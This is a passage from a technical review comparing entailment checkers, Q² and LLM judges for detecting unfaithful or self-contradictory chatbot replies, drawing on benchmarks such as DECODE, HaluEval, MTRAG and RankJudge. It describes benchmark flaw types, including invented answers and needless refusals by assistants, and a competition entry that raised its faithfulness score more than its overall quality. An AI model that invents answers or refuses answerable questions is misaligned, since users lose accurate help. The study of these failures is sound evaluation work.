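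Pairing also discards the other speaker's turns, which a turn may depend on for its meaning. Suppose a user asks whether a hotel allows dogs, and the assistant replies, "Yes, it does." Later the user asks whether it has a pool, and the assistant replies, "No, it doesn't." The checker receives only the two replies, which look like a contradiction. It could also miss a real contradiction between two answers about dogs if they were worded less directly. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A developer could reduce it by merging each reply with the question before it, as with single questions and answers.

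Some conflicts also involve more than two turns. If the assistant quotes €100 a night, confirms a booking for two nights, and then asks for €300, the three turns conflict although no two of them do. *SKG-Eval* (2026) keeps a running graph of the facts the assistant has committed to, so an evaluator can check a new turn against all of them. An LLM judge also seems to need some record of the conversation, since Lewis and colleagues found dialogue context essential for detecting contradictions even with strong models.

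### Corrections

Speakers often change or correct what they said earlier, and the history then contains both versions. Suppose the hotel assistant tells the user, "Cancelling is always free." It later adds, "Sorry, that was wrong. It's free until 48 hours before arrival, and after that you pay for one night." The user asks about cancelling the day before arrival, and the assistant replies, "If you cancel the day before, you'll pay for one night."

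This last reply agrees with the policy and with the assistant's latest statement, but the pairing method also compares it with the first statement. The results might be as follows (the figures are invented).

| Earlier turn | Probability that the last reply contradicts it |
|---|---|
| "Cancelling is always free." | 0.95 |
| The correction | 0.02 |

The maximum is 0.95, so the system reports a self-contradiction. The opposite error can occur if a developer instead checks whether the history supports the reply and keeps the highest P(entailment). If the assistant repeated its old mistake and told the user that cancelling the day before is free, the withdrawn statement would entail the reply and the system would accept it.

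Joining the turns into one premise doesn't solve the problem. A reader would understand that the correction replaces the first statement, but formal logic has no such rule, since a contradictory premise implies every statement. A checker has also had little chance to learn the rule, because most NLI training premises are single sentences. The same problem arises when the user makes the correction, for example by changing a booking from two nights to three, and the developer counts the user's words as evidence.

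DECODE doesn't show how often this causes errors, because Nie and colleagues didn't design any of their four tests around corrections. The argument for this cause is based on how the scores work, not on a measured error rate. Some designers of dialogue systems treat corrections as a separate case. *MARRS* (2023), which helps a voice assistant work out what users are referring to, has a component that rewrites the user's last request so that it makes sense without the conversation. The component distinguishes "correction by repetition" from pronouns and omissions. But it works on users' requests, so it doesn't show how an entailment checker would handle an assistant's correction.

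A checker could also record when each statement was made and give priority to the latest. The graph in *SKG-Eval* would allow this because it stores turn numbers. But order alone can't distinguish a correction from a self-contradiction, because in both a later statement conflicts with an earlier one. The difference is that a speaker who is correcting a mistake usually acknowledges it.

### Changing the training data and the score

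Steen and colleagues tried to fix the small-talk problem without making the checker larger. They made three changes to a 350-million-parameter model that had already been trained on several NLI datasets.

The first was to its training data. They wrote ten phrases that should not affect a judgment of faithfulness, such as "I am not sure, but" and "I love that!", and put a random one in front of each hypothesis in an existing NLI dataset. They left the labels unchanged, so the model could learn that such phrases make no difference. Training on the 162,865 altered pairs and the same number of originals took about three hours at first, and later runs took much less time.

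The second change was to the score. Instead of P(entailment) alone, they used

score = P(entailment) − P(contradiction)

which runs from −1 to 1. Two replies with the same P(entailment) of 0.30, but contradiction probabilities of 0.10 and 0.65, now score 0.20 and −0.35. This helps with small talk because a remark such as "I love American pancakes" normally makes the checker return neutral, not contradiction. When Steen and colleagues examined the scores, they found about 2,700 faithful replies and other texts with a P(entailment) near zero. The checker had classified almost all of these as neutral, whereas nearly everything it classified as a contradiction really was unfaithful.

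The third change uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and is normally used only during training. Steen and colleagues left it on during scoring, ran each pair through the network 15 times and averaged the results. This is similar to averaging the results of several slightly different models, but without training each one separately.

The tests used nine *TRUE* datasets, leaving out the two claim datasets. The table gives AUC multiplied by 100, and the last three columns show the effect of each change alone. All the dialogue results are for single replies.

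| Dataset | Original checker | All three changes | Subtracting contradiction | Dropout | Added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q² replies | 79.8 | 89.4 | +6.5 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| DialFact | 81.8 | 92.5 | +9.1 | +1.3 | +3.3 |
| BEGIN | 80.4 | 79.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Average of nine | 79.8 | 83.2 | +1.9 | +0.8 | +1.6 |

The improved checker beats the 11-billion-parameter one on average (83.2 against 81.5) with about a thirtieth of the parameters. Without dropout, it needs only one pass per reply and still averages 82.7. The choice of phrases doesn't seem to matter much. In ten training runs, each using a random five of the ten phrases, the AUC on the Q² replies never fell below 88.1.

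Most of the improvement on dialogue comes from subtracting the contradiction probability. With the subtraction and dropout, but without the added phrases, the checker reached 86.3 on the Q² replies and 91.2 on DialFact. This limits the repair, because invented details are often neutral too. If the hotel assistant made up a refund period that the policy doesn't mention, subtracting a low contradiction probability would do little to distinguish the invention from harmless small talk.

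DialFact may make the new score look better than it would elsewhere. The DialFact portion of *TRUE* appears to be the validation set without the purely personal replies, since the counts match almost exactly. In that set, 3,363 replies contradict the evidence and 1,986 merely lack support. The gain could be smaller for a chatbot that usually errs by adding unsupported details.

BEGIN is the exception, apparently because of how the dataset was made. In the version used by *TRUE*, replies containing "I" really are less likely to be faithful (correlation −0.35). The annotation guidelines don't explain this correlation, but the replies come from only two language models, GPT-2 and T5. Steen and colleagues couldn't tell which model wrote which reply, so they looked at a later version of BEGIN that includes replies from the same two models and records their origin. There, GPT-2 used "I" more often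 than T5 and was also less faithful, even in replies without "I".

In BEGIN, personal talk happens to be a clue that a reply is unfaithful, and a checker that ignores such talk loses that clue. Its slightly lower score there is therefore only weak evidence against the repair. The researchers found signs of a similar bias in the later version, in which one system writes most of the faithful replies and seldom uses "I".

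### Asking questions about the reply

Q² checks a reply in parts rather than all at once. It marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, and a language model writes a question for each one, with that name or phrase as the answer. Another model then answers each question from the source, and an entailment checker compares the two answers.

In one of the paper's examples, the source describes the giant panda as a vulnerable species that relies on conservation. The chatbot replies that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". The system takes "vulnerable species" from the reply as an answer and generates the question "What are they reliant on?" The question scores 0 because the answer in the source is "conservation". A checker that compares whole texts could easily miss this error because the reply and the source share most of their important words.

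If the two answers are identical, the question scores 1. Otherwise the checker compares them, with the question placed before each to provide context. Entailment scores 1 and contradiction scores 0. If the checker returns neutral, the score is the word overlap between the answers. A question the source can't answer also scores 0. The reply's score is the average over its questions.

Two filters remove bad questions. The first has the question-answering model answer each question from the reply itself, and drops the question if the answer doesn't match the phrase used to generate the question. The second removes personal talk by dropping questions that have "I" or "you" as the subject or contain "my" or "your".

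Honovich and colleagues compared this method, Q², with an entailment checker applied to the whole reply, using 300 faithful and 300 unfaithful replies and a threshold of 0.5. Q² classified 77.3% of the replies correctly, and the checker 65.3%. They flagged similar shares of the unfaithful replies (86.7% for Q² and 83.7% for the checker), but Q² passed 67.9% of the faithful replies while the checker passed only 46.8%. This is what one would expect if small talk was causing false alarms. The researchers did not tune the threshold, so both methods might do better with a different one.

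The filters don't catch all small talk. When a chatbot wrote, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue", one of the questions was "What is purple?" The answer from the reply was "my favorite color", which didn't match the source. The filter missed this because the word "my" was in the answer, not in the question.

The second filter can also remove facts. The hotel reply "No, sorry, you'd pay for one night then" might lead to the question "What would you pay for then?", which has "you" as its subject. Customer service chatbots phrase many of their factual claims this way.

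Pronouns also remain a problem. Q² tends to generate poor questions from a reply such as "he won an album of his own in 2015" because it can't identify who "he" is. If no valid question is left, Q² runs an entailment checker on the whole text instead. This happened for about 6–8% of the replies selected for the labelled set but for around 20% of randomly chosen ones, which contain more chit-chat.

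### Training on dialogue

A more direct fix is to train the checker on conversations. Welleck and colleagues did this for self-contradiction using Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which each speaker plays a character described by a few sentences. Annotators reduced each description sentence to a three-part fact, such as (I, have_pet, dog), and the researchers matched the facts to turns in the conversations. Two sentences expressing the same fact became an entailment pair, and two whose facts conflict, such as being short and being tall or having different numbers of sisters, became a contradiction pair. This gave 310,110 training pairs.

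Accuracy depended heavily on the training data. A network trained on SNLI, an NLI dataset based on image captions, labelled only 47.0% of the dialogue test pairs correctly. The same type of network reached 90.0% when trained on Dialogue NLI, and a stronger one reached 92.5%. The gap reflects different labelling rules as well as conversational language. In Dialogue NLI, for example, a sentence that mentions "my chess tournaments" entails "i like to play chess", an inference that a network wouldn't learn from captions.

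Nie and colleagues also found that training on suitable conversations helps. With the pairing method, a network trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 77.4% on the main DECODE test and 73.2% on the chatbot conversations. Training it on DECODE instead raised the scores to 93.2% and 84.7%.

Such training doesn't carry over to faithfulness. Dziri and colleagues built a faithfulness dataset from FaithDial, using about 14,000 original replies that annotators had marked as hallucinated and 20,000 faithful replies, many of which the annotators had rewritten. They trained a classifier, called a critic, to decide from the source and the reply whether the reply is faithful. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on DECODE, Dialogue NLI and MNLI. The table shows accuracy on single replies.

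| Training data | Accuracy on BEGIN | Accuracy on FaithDial critic data |
|---|---|---|
| DECODE | 58.8% | 38.5% |
| Dialogue NLI | 59.8% | 30.9% |
| MNLI | 61.1% | 81.6% |
| FaithDial critic data | 71.6% | 86.5% |

Models trained to find contradictions between turns did much worse on the FaithDial data than one trained on MNLI. A likely reason is that many hallucinated replies add to the source without contradicting it, so they resemble the consistent pairs in DECODE. Results on DialFact were similar. A model trained on Dialogue NLI scored 43.3% and one trained on DECODE scored 37.8%, although DECODE has only two labels and DialFact needs three. A faithfulness checker seems to need training examples that pair replies with their sources, not just conversational language.

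The critic's training data also reflect FaithDial's strict treatment of personal remarks. Many of the hallucinated replies contain invented experiences, while the rewritten ones avoid them or identify the speaker as a bot. The critic can therefore learn to associate personal talk with unfaithful replies, whereas Steen and colleagues trained their checker to ignore short personal phrases. If a chatbot claimed to love surfing and then described the sport correctly, the critic would probably reject the reply, while their checker would probably accept it.

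## Which metric agrees better with human labels on the same replies?

Most comparisons so far test entailment checkers against each other. Few test a checker and an LLM judge on the same labelled dialogue replies, which is what a developer needs to choose between them. In the most direct comparisons, the judge did better on dialogue replies, while entailment-based metrics did better on answers to single questions. But the judge was a small model from 2024, and the clearest contrast comes from a dataset with artificial errors.

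### One judge and several other metrics

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses five sets of labelled texts. Three come from BEGIN and contain replies to conversations from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat. The other two come from HaluEval, a benchmark with planted errors. One contains answers to single questions, and the other contains dialogue replies. Each label applies to one reply or answer, not to a whole conversation.

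The metrics include the version of Q² that compares answers with an NLI model, and the critic that Dziri and colleagues trained on FaithDial. The results call the judge "GPT-4", but the appendix lists it as GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. On BEGIN, the judge receives the source, the dialogue history and the reply, and chooses one of five descriptions of how the reply relates to the source. Its choice counts as a hallucination flag if the description says that the reply conflicts with the source or history, or that it adds information missing from the source, even if that information is true.

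The main results use two different measures, so Q²'s figures can't be compared with those of the judge and the critic. Q² returns a graded score, so its figures are areas under the precision–recall curve. The judge and the critic return a yes or a no, so theirs are weighted F1, which averages the F1 for hallucinated replies and the F1 for faithful replies according to how common each kind is. Q² falls from 0.82 on HaluEval's questions to 0.54 on its dialogue, where guessing would give about 0.5. The critic scores between 0.74 and 0.83 on BEGIN but only 0.49 on HaluEval dialogue. The judge has the highest average, 0.74.

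The table shows the weighted F1 for every metric, taken from the paper's appendix. The last column is calculated from the share of hallucinated texts in each set and isn't in the paper.

| Texts | Judge | Q² | FaithDial critic | Ensemble | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, CMU-DoG | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BEGIN, Topical-Chat | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
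| BEGIN, *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

On this common measure, Q² still does much worse on HaluEval's dialogue than on its questions (0.63 against 0.87), while the judge does somewhat better on dialogue (0.74 against 0.66).

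The results on BEGIN are less impressive than they look, because over 80% of the CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat replies are hallucinated and a program that flagged every reply would score about 0.75. The critic nearly does that, flagging 2,843 of the 2,950 CMU-DoG replies and 3,704 of the 3,805 Topical-Chat replies. It did well on the *Wizard of Wikipedia* replies, scoring 0.83, but it was trained on FaithDial, an edited version of the same collection. The critic seems to do well only on conversations like those in its training data.

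On Topical-Chat, by contrast, the judge must have missed at least a third of the hallucinated replies, because it flagged only 1,993 replies and about 3,100 are hallucinated.

Q²'s low scores on BEGIN may partly reflect a bad threshold. Flagging every CMU-DoG reply would have raised its weighted F1 from 0.40 to 0.75, so the threshold wasn't the best one for that set. Its area under the precision–recall curve on that set, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is 0.73.

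Kulkarni and colleagues also built an ensemble from the judge, the critic, Q², a measure of similarity between reply and source, and a model trained to rate consistency. They combined the five scores with factor analysis of mixed data, which finds the direction in which numerical and yes-or-no variables vary most. The main results report the ensemble's precision–recall area, which averages 0.72, close to the judge's score. But it ranges from 0.42 on HaluEval dialogue to 0.96 on BEGIN's *Wizard of Wikipedia* replies. The ensemble flagged all but one reply in each of the other two BEGIN sets.

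On HaluEval dialogue, the ensemble's weighted F1 is lower than that of four of its five members. Factor analysis doesn't use the human labels, so the direction of greatest variation may not be the one that separates faithful replies from unfaithful ones. The five metrics also agree poorly with one another, which makes it harder for such methods to find a common signal.

### How HaluEval got its labels

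HaluEval uses questions from HotpotQA and conversations from OpenDialKG. For each, ChatGPT was prompted to write a plausible but incorrect alternative to the original answer or reply. The original is labeled faithful and ChatGPT's version hallucinated, so the label depends on where the text came from, not on a person's comparison of the text with its source. Agreement with HaluEval therefore isn't, strictly, agreement with human judgments of faithfulness.

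This matters most for dialogue, because an original reply can contain a personal remark or a fact that the source lacks. A metric that flags such a reply is following the strict definition of faithfulness, but HaluEval counts the flag as an error. If this happens often, metrics should flag more dialogue replies than HaluEval labels hallucinated. HaluEval labels half of them hallucinated, but the critic flagged 87% of all dialogue replies, Q² 69% and the judge 66%. Half the answers to the questions are also labelled hallucinated, but all three metrics flagged fewer than half of those. These figures don't show how many of the extra flags on dialogue were reasonable.

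Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) point out in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* that the planted errors also tend to share more words with the source than the faithful texts do. They therefore treated high word overlap as a sign of hallucination, and this rule reached an AUC of 0.817 on the questions. Length is probably part of the reason, since a faithful answer may be a single word such as "two", which leaves little to overlap with a passage.

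In BEGIN, by contrast, supported replies share more words with their sources than unsupported ones do. A rule that treated overlap as suspicious would also be useless to the hotel in the earlier examples, because it would rate an exact quotation of the cancellation policy as the chatbot's most suspicious reply. Faujdar and Kadvani recommend a weighted average of an entailment checker's score and a similarity score, which had the highest AUC on questions (0.873) and on dialogue (0.749). But this average also counts similarity to the source against a reply, so its gain over the checker alone may well disappear outside HaluEval.

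### A plain checker on the same benchmark

Q² represents entailment checkers poorly because it uses its NLI model only to compare short answers. Faujdar and Kadvani used HaluEval to test a plain entailment checker, a DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters. The premise was the first 800 characters of the source, followed by up to 200 characters from the end of the question or dialogue history. The hypothesis was the answer or reply, and the score was 1 − P(entailment). They chose a threshold on 1,000 examples of each task and tested on another 2,000.

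The checker's AUC was 0.795 on questions and 0.713 on dialogue, a much smaller drop than Q²'s. On dialogue it was the best single method tested, ahead of three overlap or similarity measures that scored between 0.612 and 0.656. The study didn't include an LLM judge because it was limited to methods that run on a laptop.

The score on questions is probably lower than it could be, because many of the false alarms were for short answers such as "Queen Margrethe II". The checker received the question as part of the premise and only the name as the hypothesis, so it had no complete statement to test. Merging each question with its answer, as Chen and colleagues did, might have raised the score and widened the gap between the two tasks.

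Both studies used HaluEval, so the plain checker can be compared with the judge. The table shows the share of texts each metric classified correctly. The studies drew their samples separately, so small differences mean little, but about half of the texts in each sample were hallucinated.

| Metric | HaluEval questions | HaluEval dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 66% | 74% |
| Q² | 87% | 65% |
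| Plain checker | 77% | 64% |

The plain checker shows the same pattern as Q². It beats the judge by 11 points on questions and trails it by 10 on dialogue. A newer judge might beat the checker on both, and a checker with Steen and colleagues' improvements might close the gap on dialogue.

Although AUC fell only modestly from questions to dialogue, the kind of mistakes the checker made changed a lot. On questions, it caught 62.5% of the hallucinated answers and, judging from its precision and accuracy, passed about 91% of the faithful ones. On dialogue, it caught 78.1% of the hallucinated replies but passed only about half of the faithful ones. Honovich and colleagues got a similar result when they applied a checker to whole replies.

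The entailment checker can rank single dialogue replies when it has the right source, and its AUC of 0.713 is high enough to help decide which replies a person should review first. But it is fair to say that the checker breaks down when a developer uses it to block replies automatically, because it would block half of the good ones. The improved checker of Steen and colleagues did considerably better on two other dialogue datasets.

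### Evidence that doesn't fit in the premise

Neither study shows how well a checker works on a long conversation. In Faujdar and Kadvani's test, the premise included only the last 200 characters of history, or about two or three short messages. Another of their experiments, on HaluEval's summaries, gives some idea of what happens when the evidence is too long for the premise. The documents have a median length of 3,458 characters, so a premise of 800 characters leaves out about three-quarters of a typical document. Faujdar and Kadvani varied the length of the premise, then tried dividing the document into pieces.

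| Premise | AUC |
|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| 800-character pieces, lowest sentence score | 0.633 |
| 800-character pieces, average sentence score | 0.683 |

A longer premise helps at first because it contains more of the evidence. But at 3,200 characters, the typical premise has 629 tokens, and the model's configuration allows for 512. The software still returns a score, without cutting off the excess or reporting an error, but the scores are less accurate.

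The last two rows use SummaC's method with larger pieces of the document instead of single sentences, and take either the average or the lowest of the summary's sentence scores. Averaging raised the AUC from 0.567 to 0.683 with the same model, so the missing text caused much of the original failure. It also needed about 20 times as many comparisons, which would take roughly five seconds per summary on the study's laptop, since that handled 3.9 texts per second with one comparison each.

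A dialogue history can easily grow longer than these documents. If the premise keeps only the latest messages, it loses a guest's early statement that they need two rooms, and if it keeps only the first ones, it may lose the message that the assistant is replying to. Dividing the history into pieces keeps everything, but it can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Keeping the highest score from any piece also brings back the problem of withdrawn statements. Dividing the text may therefore help less with conversations than with documents, and the experiment on summaries can't show how much less.

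### Human ratings in longer conversations

Ratings of real models' replies avoid the problem of artificial errors. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) collected such ratings for a benchmark of 110 conversations, which average 7.7 question-reply pairs each and concern Wikipedia articles, personal finance, government websites and technical documentation. Annotators wrote the questions while chatting with a working system, replacing unsuitable passages and correcting its replies. This produced 842 tasks, in each of which a model writes one reply given the whole conversation up to that point. Unlike in FaithDial, a reply may be faithful to either the passages or earlier turns.

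For 159 of these tasks, three annotators rated replies by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, along with the human-corrected reference reply. They scored faithfulness, appropriateness, naturalness and completeness from 1 to 4, and also chose the better reply in each pair. The annotators agreed on faithfulness in 89.6% of cases, but this figure is lenient because it counts cases where two gave the same score and the third was one point away. Faithfulness scores on the answerable questions also averaged between 3.5 and 3.8, which left little room to disagree.

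The table shows how well five automatic metrics matched the annotators' preferences, using Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

| Metric | Correlation with overall preference |
|---|---|
| LLM judges with a reference reply (median of four) | 0.33 |
| Combined overlap measures with a reference reply and passages | 0.24 |
| RAGAS faithfulness judge | 0.01 |
| RAGAS answer relevance | −0.03 |
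| LLM judge of general quality, no reference reply | −0.17 |

RAGAS is a set of metrics for chatbots that answer from documents. Its faithfulness judge's scores barely correlate with people's preferences, but this doesn't mean it measures faithfulness badly. Most of the replies were fairly faithful, so people may have chosen between them for other reasons, such as completeness. For example, a hotel guest might prefer a reply that also explains how to cancel over one that says only "You'd pay for one night", even though both are faithful.

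The correlations with rated faithfulness are much higher, ranging from 0.27 to 0.69 across six automatic metrics on the two models' replies. Katsis and colleagues single out the RAGAS judge and Bert-K-Precision as metrics that track the faithfulness ratings well without needing a reference reply. Bert-K-Precision measures how closely the words of the reply match words in the passages in meaning, and uses neither a judge nor an entailment test. So an LLM judge isn't the only kind of metric that can follow human ratings here. None of the six metrics was an entailment checker, so the study can't show whether one would have done as well.

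Some indirect evidence also suggests that the RAGAS judge can handle later turns. It gave GPT-4o's replies an average score of 0.86 for the first question in a conversation and 0.74 for later ones. If the conversation history were making the judge score replies too low, the reference replies should have lost ground too, but their average fell only from 0.89 to 0.86. Most of the drop is therefore probably due to GPT-4o, which also had trouble with questions that the passages couldn't answer.

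Reference replies can contain mistakes too. In one conversation about the comic-book hero Doctor Strange, the user asks how many films he appears in. GPT-4o's list includes *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, a real film that isn't in the passages, so the reply is unfaithful on that point. The reference reply lists *The Amazing Spider-Man* as a film, but the passage is referring to a comic series in which he regularly appears. A metric that compares replies with this reference would reward a model for making the same mistake.

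A later competition based on MTRAG shows how a system can raise its faithfulness score without improving much overall. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry. Seven models each wrote a reply, and GPT-4o-mini picked the most faithful one. On answerable questions, this raised the RAGAS faithfulness score to 0.998, from 0.922 with a random pick. The overall score, which also reflects similarity to the reference reply, rose only from 0.760 to 0.785. On questions too vague to answer, the system did slightly worse than the best single model. Bondarenko and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini sometimes picked a confident reply over one that asked the user what they meant.

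### Replies that decline to answer

If a guest asks whether the hotel allows dogs and the chatbot has only the cancellation policy, it should reply with something like "I don't have information about that". But the policy doesn't entail this sentence, so an entailment checker would probably give it a low score. LLM judges can also score such replies too low. On 55 unanswerable questions in MTRAG, the RAGAS judge gave the reference replies an average of 0.18, about the same as it gave replies from GPT-4o (0.19) and Llama (0.21), although those two models usually tried to answer anyway.

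Katsis and colleagues therefore use a separate LLM judge to detect whether a reply declines to answer, and adjust the score accordingly.

| Question | Reply answers at least partly | Reply declines |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, at least partly | The metric's own score | 0 |
| Unanswerable | 0 | 1 |

With this rule, the reference replies' score rises from 0.18 to 0.87, while GPT-4o and Llama both score 0.20. On these questions, the adjusted score is the share of replies that the extra judge classifies as declining to answer, so the judge classified 13% of the reference replies some other way. Its overall accuracy was above 97% in a test of mostly answerable questions.

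The rule requires knowing in advance whether the passages can answer the question. A benchmark has labels for this, but a developer monitoring a live chatbot doesn't. For unanswerable questions, the score depends only on whether the reply declines to answer, so the faithfulness metric doesn't affect it.

In the competition, all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages, so a system could get full marks on them by declining whenever passages were missing. Bondarenko and colleagues used this shortcut and criticise the benchmark for allowing it. In practice, a search for a hotel's dog policy would usually return some passage, perhaps the cancellation policy, and the chatbot would have to identify it as irrelevant.

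*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) adds 666 tasks to the benchmark and a separate judge for vague questions, where the right reply asks for clarification. It also replaces GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download, and reports that agreement with the earlier human ratings stayed the same or improved slightly. It leaves out messages such as "Hi" and "Thank you" because there is still no suitable metric for the replies. MTRAG contains ten such tasks and doesn't score them either, and Kulkarni and colleagues removed BEGIN's generic replies before their comparison. These exclusions make scoring easier, but a metric for a live chatbot would have to handle the excluded replies too.

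## How reliable are LLM judges on conversations, and what biases their scores?

In most of the comparisons so far, the judge scored a single reply. A judge that assesses a whole conversation also has to work out which assistant turn is at fault. RankJudge, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, tests how well judges do this. Other studies look for biases, which are features of a text or prompt that change a judge's score without changing the quality of the reply. Most of these studies asked judges which single answer or summary was better overall, so their results may not apply to scoring the faithfulness of dialogue.

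### Finding one flaw in a conversation

In RankJudge, a judge compares two conversations and earns credit only if it identifies the better one, the flawed turn in the other and the type of flaw. Each conversation has three assistant turns and there are seven types of flaw, so a judge that guessed would earn credit about once in 42 attempts. GPT-5.5 writes the conversations, which are about machine-learning papers, biomedical texts and companies' annual reports.

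GPT-5.5 writes the two conversations separately, because if they differed in only one turn, a judge could find the flaw just by comparing them. It builds the same kind of difficulty into both. For example, if the flaw is an invented answer, the user in the better conversation also asks something the document doesn't cover, but the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The flawed turn must also match the others in tone and length.

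| Flaw | What the assistant does in the flawed turn | Pairs in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Invented answer | Confidently answers a question that the document can't answer | 104 |
| Self-contradiction | Quietly changes a correct claim from an earlier turn | 88 |
| Evasion | Talks around the question without giving the key facts | 108 |
| Disorganisation | Buries the answer in a muddle of correct details | 30 |
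| Forgotten instruction | Breaks a rule that the user set earlier | 79 |
| Missing clarification | Picks one meaning of an ambiguous question instead of asking | 103 |
| Needless refusal | Says that the document doesn't answer a question when it does | 140 |

Only the invented answers are faithfulness errors by definition. A self-contradiction will often be unfaithful too, since the earlier claim agreed with the document. The other five types make up 460 of the 652 pairs, and a faithfulness metric should mostly ignore them. A high rating on RankJudge therefore shows that a judge assesses conversations well in general, but only partly shows that it checks them well against a source.

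GPT-5.5 also checks whether each pair has the flaw in the intended turn and whether the document supports every factual claim in the other turns. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. Tang and colleagues then removed 118 that every judge got right or every judge got wrong, 17 that they rejected by hand, and the hardest 5% of the rest.

Instead of simply reporting accuracy, they rate judges much as chess federations rate players. Each judgment is a match between a judge and a pair of conversations, and the judge wins if it gets everything right. A judge with rating R_j beats a pair with rating R_q with probability

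P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_q − R_j)/400))

so harder pairs have higher ratings. The 21 judges range from 1959 down to 762. The last two columns below apply the formula to the median rating of two flaw types (849 for invented answers and 1525 for missing clarification). These figures aren't in the paper, and they are rough because the formula assumes that each judge is equally skilled at all types.

| Judge | Rank | Rating | Chance on a typical invented answer | Chance on a typical missing clarification |
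|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1959 | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1867 | 99.7% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 1695 | 99% | 73% |
| Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1510 | 98% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 867 | 53% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 | 762 | 38% | 1% |

This is encouraging for faithfulness. The ratings of 18 of the 21 judges imply at least an 87% chance of judging a typical invented answer correctly. The true figure may be higher. A third of the invented-answer pairs that passed the automatic checks were removed because every judge gave the same result on them, and the judges probably got most of these right. But in these tests the whole answer is invented, in reply to a question the document doesn't cover. One invented detail in an otherwise correct reply, such as a refund period added to the hotel's real policy, is probably harder to spot.

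Weak judges also tend to give the same diagnosis whatever the flaw. At the bottom of the ranking, the share of flaws labelled as evasion is 41.6 percentage points too high, while for Gemini 3.1 Pro no type is off by more than 2 points. In one example, the assistant wrongly says it can't tell from a paper whether certain variables take part in training. GPT-OSS-20B picked the right conversation and turn but called the refusal an evasion, so it got no credit. When Tang and colleagues stopped requiring the correct flaw type, the judges stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.968).

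### How far the ratings depend on the set-up

GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and also took part as a judge. To see whether writing them helped its ranking, Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write a smaller set of pairs. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order (rank correlation 0.979), with Gemini 3.1 Pro still first.

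Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but a simple preference for the model's own text can't explain it, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. More likely, a model more easily recognises flaws that it designed, because it applies the same definition of "evasion" or "disorganisation" when writing and judging. Developers can avoid this bias by ranking judges on errors that none of them wrote.

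Opus 4.7 originally ranked eleventh, surprisingly below Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same company. Tang and colleagues studied its mistakes and tried four new prompts: one with hints about the categories, one requiring an explicit comparison of the candidate flaws, one with decision rules, and one asking for step-by-step reasoning. None raised its accuracy to the level of Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6. Tang and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how long to reason, stops reasoning too early, and they advise developers to change the judge instead of adjusting the prompt.

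That advice may be too general. With its standard prompt, Opus 4.7 came third on the conversations it had written, so a lack of general ability can't fully explain its low rating. The experiment also covers only one judge.

The human check has weaknesses too. Tang and colleagues labelled 120 pairs themselves, with one person per pair, and found 17 (14%) to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Their checking tool showed every judge's verdict, and their procedure flagged pairs that the strongest judges got wrong and weaker ones got right. This finds mistakes quickly, but the check isn't independent of the judges, and discarding the flagged pairs favours the strongest judges. Removing the hardest 5% of pairs could also favour them, although putting those pairs back barely changed the ranking.

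A developer monitoring a live chatbot has only one version of each conversation, so a judge must score it without a comparison. In a test on 100 pairs of good and flawed conversations, judges scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations over 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones, but the gap was under 1 point for the three weakest judges. The ranking of the judges also differed somewhat from their ranking in the paired test (rank correlation 0.809). A judge that can choose between two conversations may therefore be much less useful for deciding whether a single one is acceptable.

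### Order of presentation

When a judge compares two texts, its choice may depend on which comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites two possible reasons from earlier research. Language models tend to use information at the beginning and end of their input better than information in the middle, and processing text in sequence favours earlier positions.

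Researchers measure position bias by showing the judge each pair of texts twice, once in each order. A biased judge may favor whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second, and so choose a different text when the order is reversed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran this test on 1,120 pairs of answers, and the study of summaries ran it on 1,200 pairs per judge. Their definitions of the bias differ slightly, but both count choices that change when the order is reversed.

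| Judge | Texts | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Summaries | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Answers | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Answers | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Answers | 76.2% |

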